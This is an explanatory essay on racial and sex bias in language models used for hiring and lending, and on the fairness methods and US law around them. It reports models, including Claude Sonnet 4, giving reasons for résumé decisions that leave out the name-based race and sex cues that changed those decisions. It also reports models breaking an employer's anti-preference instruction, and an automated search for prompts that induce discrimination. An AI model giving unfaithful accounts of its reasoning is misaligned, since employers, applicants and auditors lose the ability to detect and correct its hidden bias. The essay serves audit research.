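Karvonen and Marks began with a kind of test models already tended to pass. They gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked for a yes or no on interviewing the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models.

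They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to more than 11, and the gap in Gemma-3-12B rose to 10. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates. The models also tended to favour women, usually by a smaller margin.

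The gaps are too large to be due to chance. Under the legal reminder, for example, Gemma-3-12B recommended interviews for 124 of 222 applications when they had Black names and for 96 when the same applications had White names.

It was hard to predict which details would matter. When the commercial models had to give their reasoning before answering, most of the racial gap under Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also limited interviews to about the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks suspected were causing the bias, left gaps of similar size in the commercial models. A description of Palantir and a job in Texas produced a bias in the same direction.

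One of the four instructions explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. Under that instruction, Gemma-3-12B still favoured Black candidates by 9.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 7.1. Both models therefore violated the employer's instruction, even though some employers might welcome a preference for Black and female candidates.

Instructions worked better in a study of mortgage lending. Bowen, Price and colleagues varied the stated race and credit score on real loan applications. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and telling them to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. But the instructions in the hiring study also seemed to work until the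 prompt described an employer. A lender that relies on such an instruction should test it again after adding its own lending policies to the prompt.

The hiring prompts were still not very realistic, because they included little about what the job required. A detailed list of required skills would give a model more to base its decision on, which might shrink the gaps. Salinas and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-4 a guide price for a bicycle.

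### One résumé, two explanations

Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for references to race or sex, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it. They found none, even where the decisions were clearly biased.

They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in extended reasoning turned on. In a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, they found 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronouns changed the decision. The reasoning didn't acknowledge race or sex for any of these résumés.

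One of these résumés described about 20 years of mostly military IT experience. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, reasoning that the skills would transfer and that the experience outweighed some formatting problems. When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the formatting and the lack of experience at a modern technology company.

If the model acknowledged race or sex in 5% of such cases, the chance of seeing no acknowledgment in 63 would be only about 4%, so the true rate is probably below 5%. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but chance can't explain most of a 10-point gap in one direction, so the reasoning must often have left out a factor that affected the decisions.

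Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, so the text has to contain much of its actual reasoning. It can screen a résumé without writing out its steps, and then produce plausible reasons for whatever it decides. If they are right, evidence that a model reasons faithfully about mathematics is only weak evidence that it gives its real reasons for rejecting a job applicant.

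### When a college reveals race

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent bias. To see whether this would be enough, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or mostly White (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta).

When the prompt included Meta's details, all four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points in both Gemma-3-12B and Mistral, and between 2 and 3 points in the other two.

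Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college reveals more than race, so the models could have been responding to differences in prestige or in what the colleges are known for. Their best evidence that race was involved comes from editing the models' activations. They located race in the activations using a separate set of invented scenarios, with no colleges to compare. Neutralising race in the activations removed most of the gap between colleges. In Gemma-3-12B, the 7.6-point advantage for the historically Black colleges became a 2-point advantage for the other colleges.

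This is fairly persuasive, since a direction that separates Black from White names is unlikely to contain much about Georgetown's computing courses. But names and colleges also signal social class, so the edit may have removed a mixture of race and class. We can't tell from the experiment how much of each it removed.

### What the edit removed

The edit is a form of erasure, applied to race and sex together. Karvonen and Marks found the directions by subtracting group averages, using Tamkin and colleagues' invented decision scenarios, and then dividing each number in the result by how much it normally varies.

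Suppose one number differs by 10 between the groups but typically varies by 100, while another differs by 2 and typically varies by 4. Without dividing by the typical variation, the first number would dominate the direction. Dividing gives 0.1 and 0.5, so the second counts for more. This step reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models, whose activations are unusually large.

Finally, they moved the activations for every word at every layer to the midpoint between the two groups along the resulting direction. A simpler method, which sets the position along that direction to zero, had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

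After the edit, the average gap was below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. Under some of the four instructions, the gap was larger than these averages. With Meta's details and one of the instructions, for instance, the edited Gemma-3-12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The table shows the results for race with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

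| Model | Interview rate before edit, White / Black | Interview rate after edit, White / Black | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | −3.7 |

Mistral's results are what an employer would hope for. White candidates did about as well as before, Black candidates lost their advantage, and the exam score barely changed.

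In Gemma-3-12B, the gap disappeared, but both groups' interview rates rose well above the original rates of 48% and 59%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias. Yet if the edit had only removed a racial preference, the new rate should have fallen between the original two. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient with everyone, and an employer that used it would interview about a quarter more people. This model also lost the most general ability, so the edit probably affected more than how it handles race and sex.

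### Equal approvals for mortgages

The mortgage applications in Tripathy and Buckmann's study were much sparser than the résumés. Each listed a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and a county. The names came from lists of 15 names for each racial group. The software restricted the model's answer to one of two letters, one for approve and one for deny.

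Gemma-3-12B approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so its decisions depended on the figures. It approved about 27% of each group. Tripathy and Buckmann also compared how strongly the model favoured one letter over the other, which could have revealed a bias too small to change a decision. They found no significant difference there either.

Of the 1,500 pairs, 12 favoured the White name and 10 favoured the Black name, so the gap and its 95% margin of error are

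(12 − 10)/1,500 = 0.13 points, and 1.96 × √22/1,500 ≈ 0.6 points.

The true gap for applications like these is therefore probably between 0.5 points in favour of Black names and 0.7 points in favour of White ones. Few of the studies of model outputs are this precise, and the result rules out a gap close to the 10 points seen in hiring.

But it only covers applications like these, with no bank name, lending policy or limit on the number of loans. This bare form resembles the first stage of the hiring study, where Gemma-3-12B also looked fair.

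Other tests of lending have found unequal treatment. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, told five open models that a Black or White man with a given credit score had walked into a bank to get a loan. Minority applicants generally got worse recommendations, but the pattern could depend on the question. One Mistral model suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants with low credit scores, but was also more confident about approving them. The five models included Llama-3.1-8B, which treated the two groups equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test. Among other differences between the tests, Cook and Kazinnik stated the applicant's race.

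### Did the internal difference really grow?

The average difference between Gemma's activations for the two groups of names grew through almost all the layers and then nearly vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it before answering.

The raw length of the difference exaggerates its growth, because the activations as a whole also get larger from layer to layer. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to lengthen noticeably, and at layer 46, where its length peaked. Part of the fall at the end may also occur because models of this kind rescale their activations just before producing an answer.

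### Turning approvals into denials

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by steering the model with it. They chose 100 pairs at random, in which the model had approved 32 of the White-named applicants and 31 of the Black-named ones. They then pushed the White-named files towards the Black average by adding 5 to 40 times the difference at one layer at a time.

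Adding 40 times the difference at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for applicants with White-associated names into denials. Adding it in early or late layers had little effect.

If nearly all of the 32 cases changed, the true share is unlikely to be much below 80%, so sampling error isn't the main problem. But the sample is too small to show whether applicants who only just qualified were easier to push into denial than strong ones.

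Pushing approved Black-named applicants towards the White average changed far fewer decisions than the opposite push, and neither push turned many denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a directional bias that tests of its outputs can't detect. But the vector doesn't act like a fixed deduction for being Black. If it did, removing it would have turned some denials of Black-named applicants into approvals.

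Tripathy and Buckmann also took the differences from late layers, where steering didn't work, and added them at layer 24, where it did. The difference from layer 46 changed all 32 approvals when multiplied by 10. They see this as evidence that the late difference still contains information relevant to the decision. That may be so, but a difference from a late layer is also longer. If it were five times as long as layer 24's own, adding 10 times the late difference would be a larger change than adding 40 times layer 24's. They don't report scaling the two to the same length, so the comparison can't show that the late difference has more effect for its length.

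### The placebo and the missing race features

Changing any name changes a model's activations, so Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it changed far fewer approvals.

This is good evidence that the activations systematically separate the two sets of names, but weaker evidence that race turned approvals into denials. Differences between names from the same group vary from pair to pair and largely cancel out when averaged, so the placebo vector is short. Multiplying it by 40 therefore changes the activations less than multiplying the racial vector by 40, and might change fewer decisions for that reason alone. A better placebo would stretch the vector to the length of the racial one, though it still wouldn't separate the effect of race from that of class.

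Tripathy and Buckmann then used sparse autoencoders to look for patterns related to race at four of Gemma's layers. The patterns that differed most between Black-named and White-named files had no recognisable connection with race. The researchers suggest that the model may spread information about race over many patterns, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. Another possibility is that the vector mostly reflects features of the names, and that "race" is the researchers' label for what those features have in common.

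Karvonen and Marks had more success with the same tool. In an exploratory analysis of résumé decisions, they found patterns related to race and sex. Models in which these patterns were more prominent tended to show larger gaps when the prompt was realistic. They don't put much weight on this result, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the main tests on two more models:

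| Model | Approval rates | Internal difference | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Equal | Lengthens, then nearly vanishes | Mainly changes approvals of White-named applicants, in middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Equal | Lengthens, then shrinks less | Mainly changes decisions on Black-named applicants, in later layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Equal | Lengthens | No reliable changes; answers become incoherent |

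Equal approvals alongside an internal difference therefore seem to be common, but the effect of steering is not. If that effect revealed a prejudice absorbed from American text about race and credit, one might expect Gemma and Qwen to show it in the same direction. Llama's failure also shows a risk in the method. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave less than half its probability to the two permitted letters, but an experiment that compared only those letters would still have recorded a "decision".

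### Bias, a capacity for bias, or fragility?

A model has a *bias* in a particular use if changing an applicant's race systematically changes its decisions. It has a *latent capacity for bias* if race doesn't affect its decisions in that use but would in other conditions, without anyone teaching it a new preference. A model is merely *fragile* if a strong enough disturbance changes its decisions regardless of what the disturbance represents.

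In the bare hiring test, Gemma-3-12B had at most a small bias. When Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta, the bias became large. The bare test had therefore missed a latent capacity for bias, which they could show using only the model's decisions.

In the mortgage test, Gemma had no detectable bias. Whether steering revealed a latent capacity or fragility depends largely on the size of the push. Changing a White name to a Black one moves the activations by one length of the steering vector on average, while steering moved them by up to 40 lengths. The vector was about 1% as long as the activations, so the largest push was about 40% as long, and no name could move them that far. The smallest push tested was five lengths. The matched pairs show that very few decisions change at about one length.

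Large pushes to a model's activations can mislead even when they produce the expected result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common ways of altering activations create combinations that the model never produces naturally. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside that range. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate pathways that play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour, and the output can then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports work on detecting such cases, which involves adding pathways to a real model that have no effect on the ordinary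 test prompts.

The denials might also come from a small part of the vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the components to which a model's behaviour is most sensitive made up 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length. Steering along those components alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested. If the racial vector contains a component like that, multiplying the whole vector by 40 could produce denials that have little to do with race.

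The best evidence against mere fragility is that the opposite push had much less effect on approved Black-named applicants. If any large disturbance caused denials, that push should have caused them too, so the direction mattered as well as the size. But these pushes test only two directions out of thousands, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length would be far more informative. It would also help to check whether the 1,500 individual differences point roughly the same way, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when they do.

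Researchers can also keep their changes to a model's activations within the natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes checking this on a Gemma 3 model by comparing the changes with the ordinary variation between activations.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, scaled their steering to the natural range and still found hidden dependence on sex and race. When they changed the stated sex on loan applications, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B predicted bad credit differed by less than 1 point between men and women. Steering suggested that the model was 5 points more likely to predict bad credit for men. When the files contained stronger indirect clues to sex, the gaps in the models' ordinary decisions moved towards the steering estimates. This is better evidence of a latent capacity than a decision that changes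 only under very strong steering, because the internal test predicted the models' behaviour on other files.

Steering was less successful at predicting the direction of racial bias. Cyberey and colleagues asked four models to convict or acquit defendants based on a short sample of their speech. Steering towards the models' representation of Black speakers raised conviction rates by 2 to 20 points. Stating that the defendant was Black lowered them by 6 to 15 points compared with stating that the defendant was White. The models' verdicts depended on race in both tests, but in opposite directions.

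The results for Gemma-3-12B are similarly puzzling. In the mortgage study, steering it towards the Black average caused denials, while in the hiring study, a Black name improved a candidate's chances. Both results could be true, since lending and hiring are different tasks. But a lender shouldn't assume from the steering result alone that any bias in real use will disadvantage Black applicants.

### Looking for an opinion about applicants

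A model can represent a person's race without representing any judgment about that person. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) therefore looked for a model's estimate of a person's expertise and tested whether it varied with race. They found a direction that separates statements by experts from statements by beginners, then used it to score candidates in a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task.

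Steering Gemma-2-9B away from expertise reduced its hiring rate from 78% to 53%, so the direction could affect decisions. The scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

A racial difference in estimated expertise is closer to a latent bias than a difference between names, because an employer would want a model to use its estimate of expertise. Even a small difference could start to affect decisions when candidates are close to the cutoff. However, the candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Since this is the opposite of what we would expect, the score may not reliably measure perceived competence in the other models.

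Tripathy and Buckmann provide some evidence of a latent capacity that doesn't depend on steering. They found that new instructions, none of which asked for racial discrimination, could make Gemma approve fewer Black-named applicants, and so could a small amount of retraining. The retraining is weaker evidence than the instructions, which left the model's parameters unchanged. It rewarded the model for treating the groups differently, and any model that can distinguish the names could learn to do that. But an automated search had selected the instructions for producing a gap, so they show what a hostile user could achieve, which may be much worse than what an ordinary lender would get by accident.

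The mortgage results make it likely that Gemma-3-12B has a latent capacity for bias. The experiments with instructions are the strongest evidence for this. Steering produced dramatic reversals, but these add less evidence than they seem to. Neither set of experiments shows that the model was biased in the test it passed.

### Which standards disagreed?

The table applies the standards to both studies, with the strict and lenient internal standards on separate rows.

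| Standard | Hiring, bare prompt | Hiring, with company details | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural parity | Nearly met | Failed | Met, within about 0.7 points |
| Faithful reasons | No gap to explain | Failed by commercial models | Not tested |
| Does not encode race | Failed by open models | Failed by open models | Failed |
| Does not use race | Little sign of use | Failed by open models | No sign of use without steering |

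Karvonen and Marks found that outputs and reasons disagreed. When the prompt included company details, the commercial models resembled Unspoken, except that the hidden influence helped Black candidates. Two output tests, one with a bare prompt and one with a detailed prompt, also gave different verdicts on the same models. Outputs and internals largely agreed once the prompt was realistic, because the decisions depended on race and neutralising race in the activations removed most of the gap.

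No single model went through all three tests. The evidence about reasoning comes from commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't edit. The open models that Karvonen and Marks edited answered only yes or no, so they gave no reasons to check. Nobody has yet shown, for one model on one task, both that the model fails to disclose the influence of race and that editing its activations removes that influence.

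Tripathy and Buckmann show that a model can meet behavioural parity and fail the strict internal standard. They recommend auditing both outputs and internal representations, partly because they think their results also reveal a bias that parity conceals. To show that the model used race in its ordinary decisions, they would need to erase the internal difference and find that decisions changed. So few decisions differed by name that erasing it could have changed very little. Gemma-3-12B still looks like Dormant on the mortgage form, but the hiring study is a good reason to test it again with a real lender's prompt.

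## Can outcomes be equalised without using the protected attribute?

A lender may want to close a gap in approval rates but may also have promised that race will play no part in its decisions. Income-only, which approves 350 of 500 White applicants and 250 of 500 Black applicants on income alone, shows how these aims conflict. Deleting race from the files won't close the gap, because they never contained it. Moving the cutoff won't close it either if Black applicants' incomes are lower throughout the range, because any single cutoff will then approve a smaller share of them, unless it approves everybody or nobody.

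The lender could set a lower cutoff for Black applicants and approve 300 people from each group, but it would then be treating people with the same income differently because of race. Many researchers hoped to avoid this by using race or sex during training, to push the model towards equal outcomes, without giving that information to the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods disparate learning processes.

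### Hair length and hiring

A model that never receives race can still infer it from other inputs. Suppose an applicant's name, postcode and school (x) together determine race (r), so that r = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, r) that uses race can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which has no race input and makes exactly the same decisions. The other inputs rarely determine race exactly, but they must carry some information about it if there is a gap in approval rates to close. Without that information, a model that doesn't receive race would approve each racial group at the same rate.

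Lipton and colleagues illustrate the effect of partial overlap with 2,000 invented job candidates, about half of them women. Past hiring had depended only on experience. A candidate with ten years had a roughly even chance of being hired, and one with twelve was almost certain to get the job. Men averaged 11 years and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. The researchers trained a model on these decisions, with experience and hair length but not sex as inputs, and constrained it to hire men and women at similar rates.

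The model closed the gap by rewarding long hair. Here is a simplified rule of the same kind, which hires anyone whose years of experience plus a third of their hair length in centimetres comes to at least 14:

| Candidate | Experience | Hair | Score | Hired before (10 years needed) | Hired now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, short hair | 12 years | 3 cm | 13 | Yes | No |
| Woman, long hair | 6 years | 30 cm | 16 | No | Yes |
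| Man, short hair | 12 years | 3 cm | 13 | Yes | No |
| Man, long hair | 6 years | 27 cm | 15 | No | Yes |

The woman with short hair has twice the experience of the man who now gets a job, but she loses out because she is an atypical member of the group the constraint was meant to help.

The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constraint raised this to 77.6%, which was the highest the method could reach but still below four-fifths. The constrained model rejected 43 people whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, including five women whose files resembled men's. *Algorithmic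 Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes how such a model favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning, so a woman applying to study machine learning could lose her place to a man applying in one of the favoured fields.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to reach a given pair of selection rates is to set a separate cutoff for each group. For example, to move Income-only to 300 approvals in each group, the lender would approve the 50 Black applicants just below the old cutoff and deny the 50 White applicants just above it, the cases it was least sure about. Nobody loses to a less qualified member of their own group, so traits such as hair length don't affect who is approved. In the admissions data, separate cutoffs made the rates almost equal and reduced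 accuracy by less than 1%. The proof assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

Hiding the attribute also gives developers a perverse incentive to use inputs that reveal sex but don't predict job performance. Such inputs are useless to an ordinary hiring model, but they help a model constrained to equalise its hiring rates.

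### Networks that learn the attribute to equalise outcomes

Large neural networks behave in a similar way. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, used about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled for traits such as "smiling", "attractive" and "male". They chose one trait for a network to predict and another to act as the protected attribute, in 72 combinations. During training, they added a penalty to the network's ordinary error:

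penalty = λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)²

A larger λ pushes a network harder towards equal selection rates. The network could respond by discarding the information that distinguishes the groups, or by distinguishing them more clearly and adjusting the scores of one. To find out which, Lohaus and colleagues trained networks with 12 values of λ for each combination and fitted a linear probe to the last layer to predict the protected attribute. The probe's accuracy tended to rise with λ in 71 of the 72 combinations, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks predicted attractiveness and sex was the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

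To test whether the networks also used the attribute, they built a second kind of network for comparison. It has two outputs: f(x), a score for the trait, and g(x), a guess at the protected attribute that is close to 0 or 1. The decision depends on whether a weighted sum is above zero:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

Suppose a lender built such a network, with g equal to 1 for applicants the network predicts are Black and 0 for everyone else, a₁ equal to 0.6 and a₂ equal to −0.3. Applicants predicted to be Black then need an f above −0.3, and everyone else needs one above 0.3. An applicant with an f of 0.1 gets the loan only if the network classifies her as Black. The formula therefore applies a different cutoff to each predicted racial group, although the network never receives anyone's race. Because both outputs are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers, the lender can merge them into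 one output, which gives the network the same structure as an ordinary one.

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this explicit method matched the penalised networks' decisions about as closely as those networks did when retrained from a different random start. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other sex. In the attractiveness networks with the most equal selection rates, this replacement changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining alone changed about 7%. For smiling, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, the replacement changed few decisions and the result was unclear.

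This is good evidence that some networks equalise outcomes by treating the sexes differently, but it is indirect. The researchers swapped the guess in their imitation of the penalised network, not in the network itself, and two networks can agree on most decisions while working differently. Sex is also far easier to infer from a face than race is from a loan file, so a loan model might identify race poorly and make mistakes like the one about hair length.

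Other methods train a network to remove the attribute from its internal representations, as the adversary did in the chest X-ray study. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect their findings to apply to these methods, at least in the last layer. Such methods usually lose more accuracy. It is still unknown whether their earlier layers separate the groups.

### Would this be disparate treatment?

In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to prohibit employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. The two-output network uses different cutoffs based on an inferred attribute. Lohaus and colleagues argue that courts often infer disparate treatment from a systematic pattern of decisions, so a penalised network that makes the same decisions should be treated the same way in law. An employer might reply that the original scores were biased.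 In the admissions experiment, a woman and a man with equal scores weren't equally qualified, because the training records had marked well-qualified women as rejected. Raising the woman's score would correct an error without giving her preference.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case that didn't involve software. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates as a group scored higher than Black candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued under Title VII and won. The Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

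In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. It applied *strict scrutiny*, which allows a racial classification only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that an employer reads too much into *Ricci* if it concludes from these cases that it is safest never to look at race while building a model. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam that the city had announced, and the city changed the rules once it had seen who passed. Applicants have no such stake in a model that an employer hasn't used yet. The Court also noted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, regardless of race.

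Her broader argument is that being aware of race differs from classifying people by it. A government that collects census data by race, or an employer that advertises more widely to attract a diverse pool of applicants, is aware of race but doesn't decide anyone's case because of it. She applies the distinction to several ways of changing a model:

| What the developer does | Example | Pauline Kim's view |
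|---|---|---|
| Corrects the data | Drops supervisors' ratings that mark down equally productive Black employees | Lawful |
| Changes what the model predicts | Predicts patients' chronic illnesses, not their medical costs | Lawful |
| Uses race in training but not in decisions | Removes inputs automatically until the racial gap is small enough | Uncertain |
| Fixes each group's share | Selects the same percentage of top scorers from each racial group | Probably unlawful |

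One model used in practice to allocate extra medical care treated past spending as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Predicting illness instead of spending substantially reduced the disparity, and the model still predicted about as well.

For the uncertain cases, she thinks a developer is safer with a substantive reason for each change, such as that an input reflects discriminatory policing, than with a target for the final totals. The penalty that Lohaus and colleagues studied is only a target for the totals, so it would be among the hardest methods to defend. She wrote before the Harvard decision, and some of the admissions cases she cites as leaving room for race-conscious decisions would now give a developer little legal support, but her distinction between awareness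 and classification doesn't depend on them.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

A developer can also keep the same training method, build many models and choose one with a small racial gap. Suppose a model judges eight out of ten applicants correctly. Its two mistakes could fall on any of 45 pairs of applicants, so 45 sets of decisions are equally accurate, and some treat the groups more equally than others. Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists. They want the law to require companies to look for one before using a model with a disparate impact.

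Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loans, agreed to let an independent monitor test whether its model's outcomes could be made more equal without using race. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than White ones. It then tried different combinations of the model's existing inputs and different settings, and found alternatives with smaller gaps whose measured performance was within the original's margin of uncertainty. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy. The two sides never agreed on how close in performance two models must be to count as equally good, a problem likely to arise in any such search.

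Companies often say that a gap is unavoidable because the groups really do repay at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. In the simplest version of their measure, a model's usefulness is the share of good payers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves. Suppose 350 of 500 White applicants and 250 of 500 Black applicants would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 600 people and scores 1. The cheapest way to equalise its approvals is to deny 100 White applicants who would have repaid, and the score falls to

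500/600 − 0/400 ≈ 0.83.

Any model that scores 0.83 or less could therefore be replaced by one that is at least as useful and has equal approval rates. A model that approves 80% of good payers and 30% of defaulters scores 0.5, so its owner can't blame its gap in approval rates on different repayment rates alone.

But the proof covers every possible set of decisions, including those made by someone who knows each applicant's race and whether they will repay. So it doesn't show that a lender could find the equal-rate model using the data it has, let alone that such a model would ignore race.

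Actual searches have produced more modest results. Laufer and colleagues retrained several kinds of model up to 100 times with small random changes, without using the protected attribute to make decisions, and kept the version with the smallest gap on separate data. On income data, this narrowed the gap among new people by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average version. One kind of model also became slightly more useful, while another became less useful. On a smaller credit dataset, the search made no significant difference. A wider search that also varied the inputs, as Upstart's monitor did, might achieve more.

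### The threat from colourblindness

Black and colleagues argue that the Harvard decision doesn't prevent such a search. They point out that the Equal Protection Clause doesn't bind private companies directly. That gives companies little protection, because Title VII does bind them, and the firefighters in *Ricci* won under it. Their better argument is that a developer who compares totals for racial groups isn't making a decision about any individual based on race.

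Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, doubt that the current Supreme Court would accept it. They distinguish between an AI system that produces unequal outcomes, one that does so by relying on proxies, and a person who pays attention to the inequality in order to reduce it. Only the person considers race, so a rule against considering race could allow the unequal outcomes but prohibit the attempt to reduce them.

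Banks and colleagues see the Court moving towards such a rule. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and he expected a "war" between it and the Constitution. In an unsigned order five weeks after *Callais*, the April 2026 voting rights decision, the Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time. Although *Callais* doesn't govern employment, they think the Court's reasoning could apply to an employer who finds a racial gap and switches to a somewhat less accurate model to narrow it.

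Because the Office of Legal Counsel focuses on conscious uses of race in lending, a lender that picks a model to help Black applicants could face more legal risk than one that uses Unspoken without knowing that it penalises them.

Someone who defends colourblindness can accept that past injustice caused the gap and still object to who bears the burden of closing it. Suppose a lender has 100 equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. It denies a White applicant whom most of the others would have approved. He did nothing to cause the injustice, and his race has no bearing on whether he will repay. If the lender had picked a model because it approved fewer Black applicants, nobody would accept the excuse that race played no part in any individual decision. Under *Feeney*, a policy has a discriminatory purpose if it was chosen "because of" its effect on a group. Chief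 Justice Roberts reasoned in a 2007 case on school integration that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop practising it. If courts allowed benign racial purposes, they would have to decide which ones qualify, and institutions with worse motives would learn to describe them in the same terms.

Pauline Kim would reply that the applicant wasn't entitled to any particular model, since a different random draw of training data might also have cost him the loan. That reply is incomplete, because a job applicant isn't entitled to the job either, yet an employer who may toss a coin to choose between equal candidates still may not choose between them by race.

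A better reply is that one lender is adding to a racial hierarchy while the other is trying to reduce it. On accounts such as Moreau's, subordination is a large part of what makes discrimination wrong. Colourblindness can also defeat itself if it extends to measurement, because a lender that never compares applicants by race can't discover that it is using something like Unspoken.

A careful defender of colourblindness would therefore let the lender measure disparities, correct faulty data and stop a model from penalising people for their race. That covers much of what Pauline Kim considers lawful. The remaining disagreement is over models that predict accurately but produce a gap because the groups' circumstances differ. The Supreme Court may soon say more about choices like these in the Montgomery County admissions case.

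### When the two standards conflict

Banning a model from encoding race guarantees equal approval rates across racial groups. But complying with the ban may require discarding income, school and anything else that differs between the groups, which could make the predictions too poor to use.

A ban on *using* race is easier to meet, but it conflicts with equal approval rates when the groups differ in the information that predicts repayment and the model already uses that information about as well as possible. Separate cutoffs for each group would equalise approvals by using race openly. Penalising unequal approval rates during training would probably lead the model to infer race or to reward an irrelevant trait that correlates with it. The lender could avoid both by ignoring useful information, but it would then make more bad loans and reject more people who would have repaid.

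Choosing among equally accurate models avoids the conflict when the existing model isn't close to that limit, or when another input predicts just as well and differs less between the groups. This lender's Black and White applicants have equally good repayment histories. If those histories predict default as well as income does, the lender can replace Income-only with a model that uses them and approve 300 people from each group. Race would then not affect the decision on any application, although the lender would have had to compare approvals by race to see that the change was worth making.

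Equalising outcomes without losing accuracy may become harder as models improve. Banks and colleagues expect that more accurate models will sometimes widen racial gaps, because they will detect more of the real differences that inequality has produced. A more accurate model also makes fewer errors that could be shifted between groups. If a lender's predictions became nearly perfect while racial groups still repaid at different rates, no equally accurate model would approve the groups at equal rates. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to decide how many good borrowers to turn away or how many bad loans to make.

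## What would a fairness audit have to examine?

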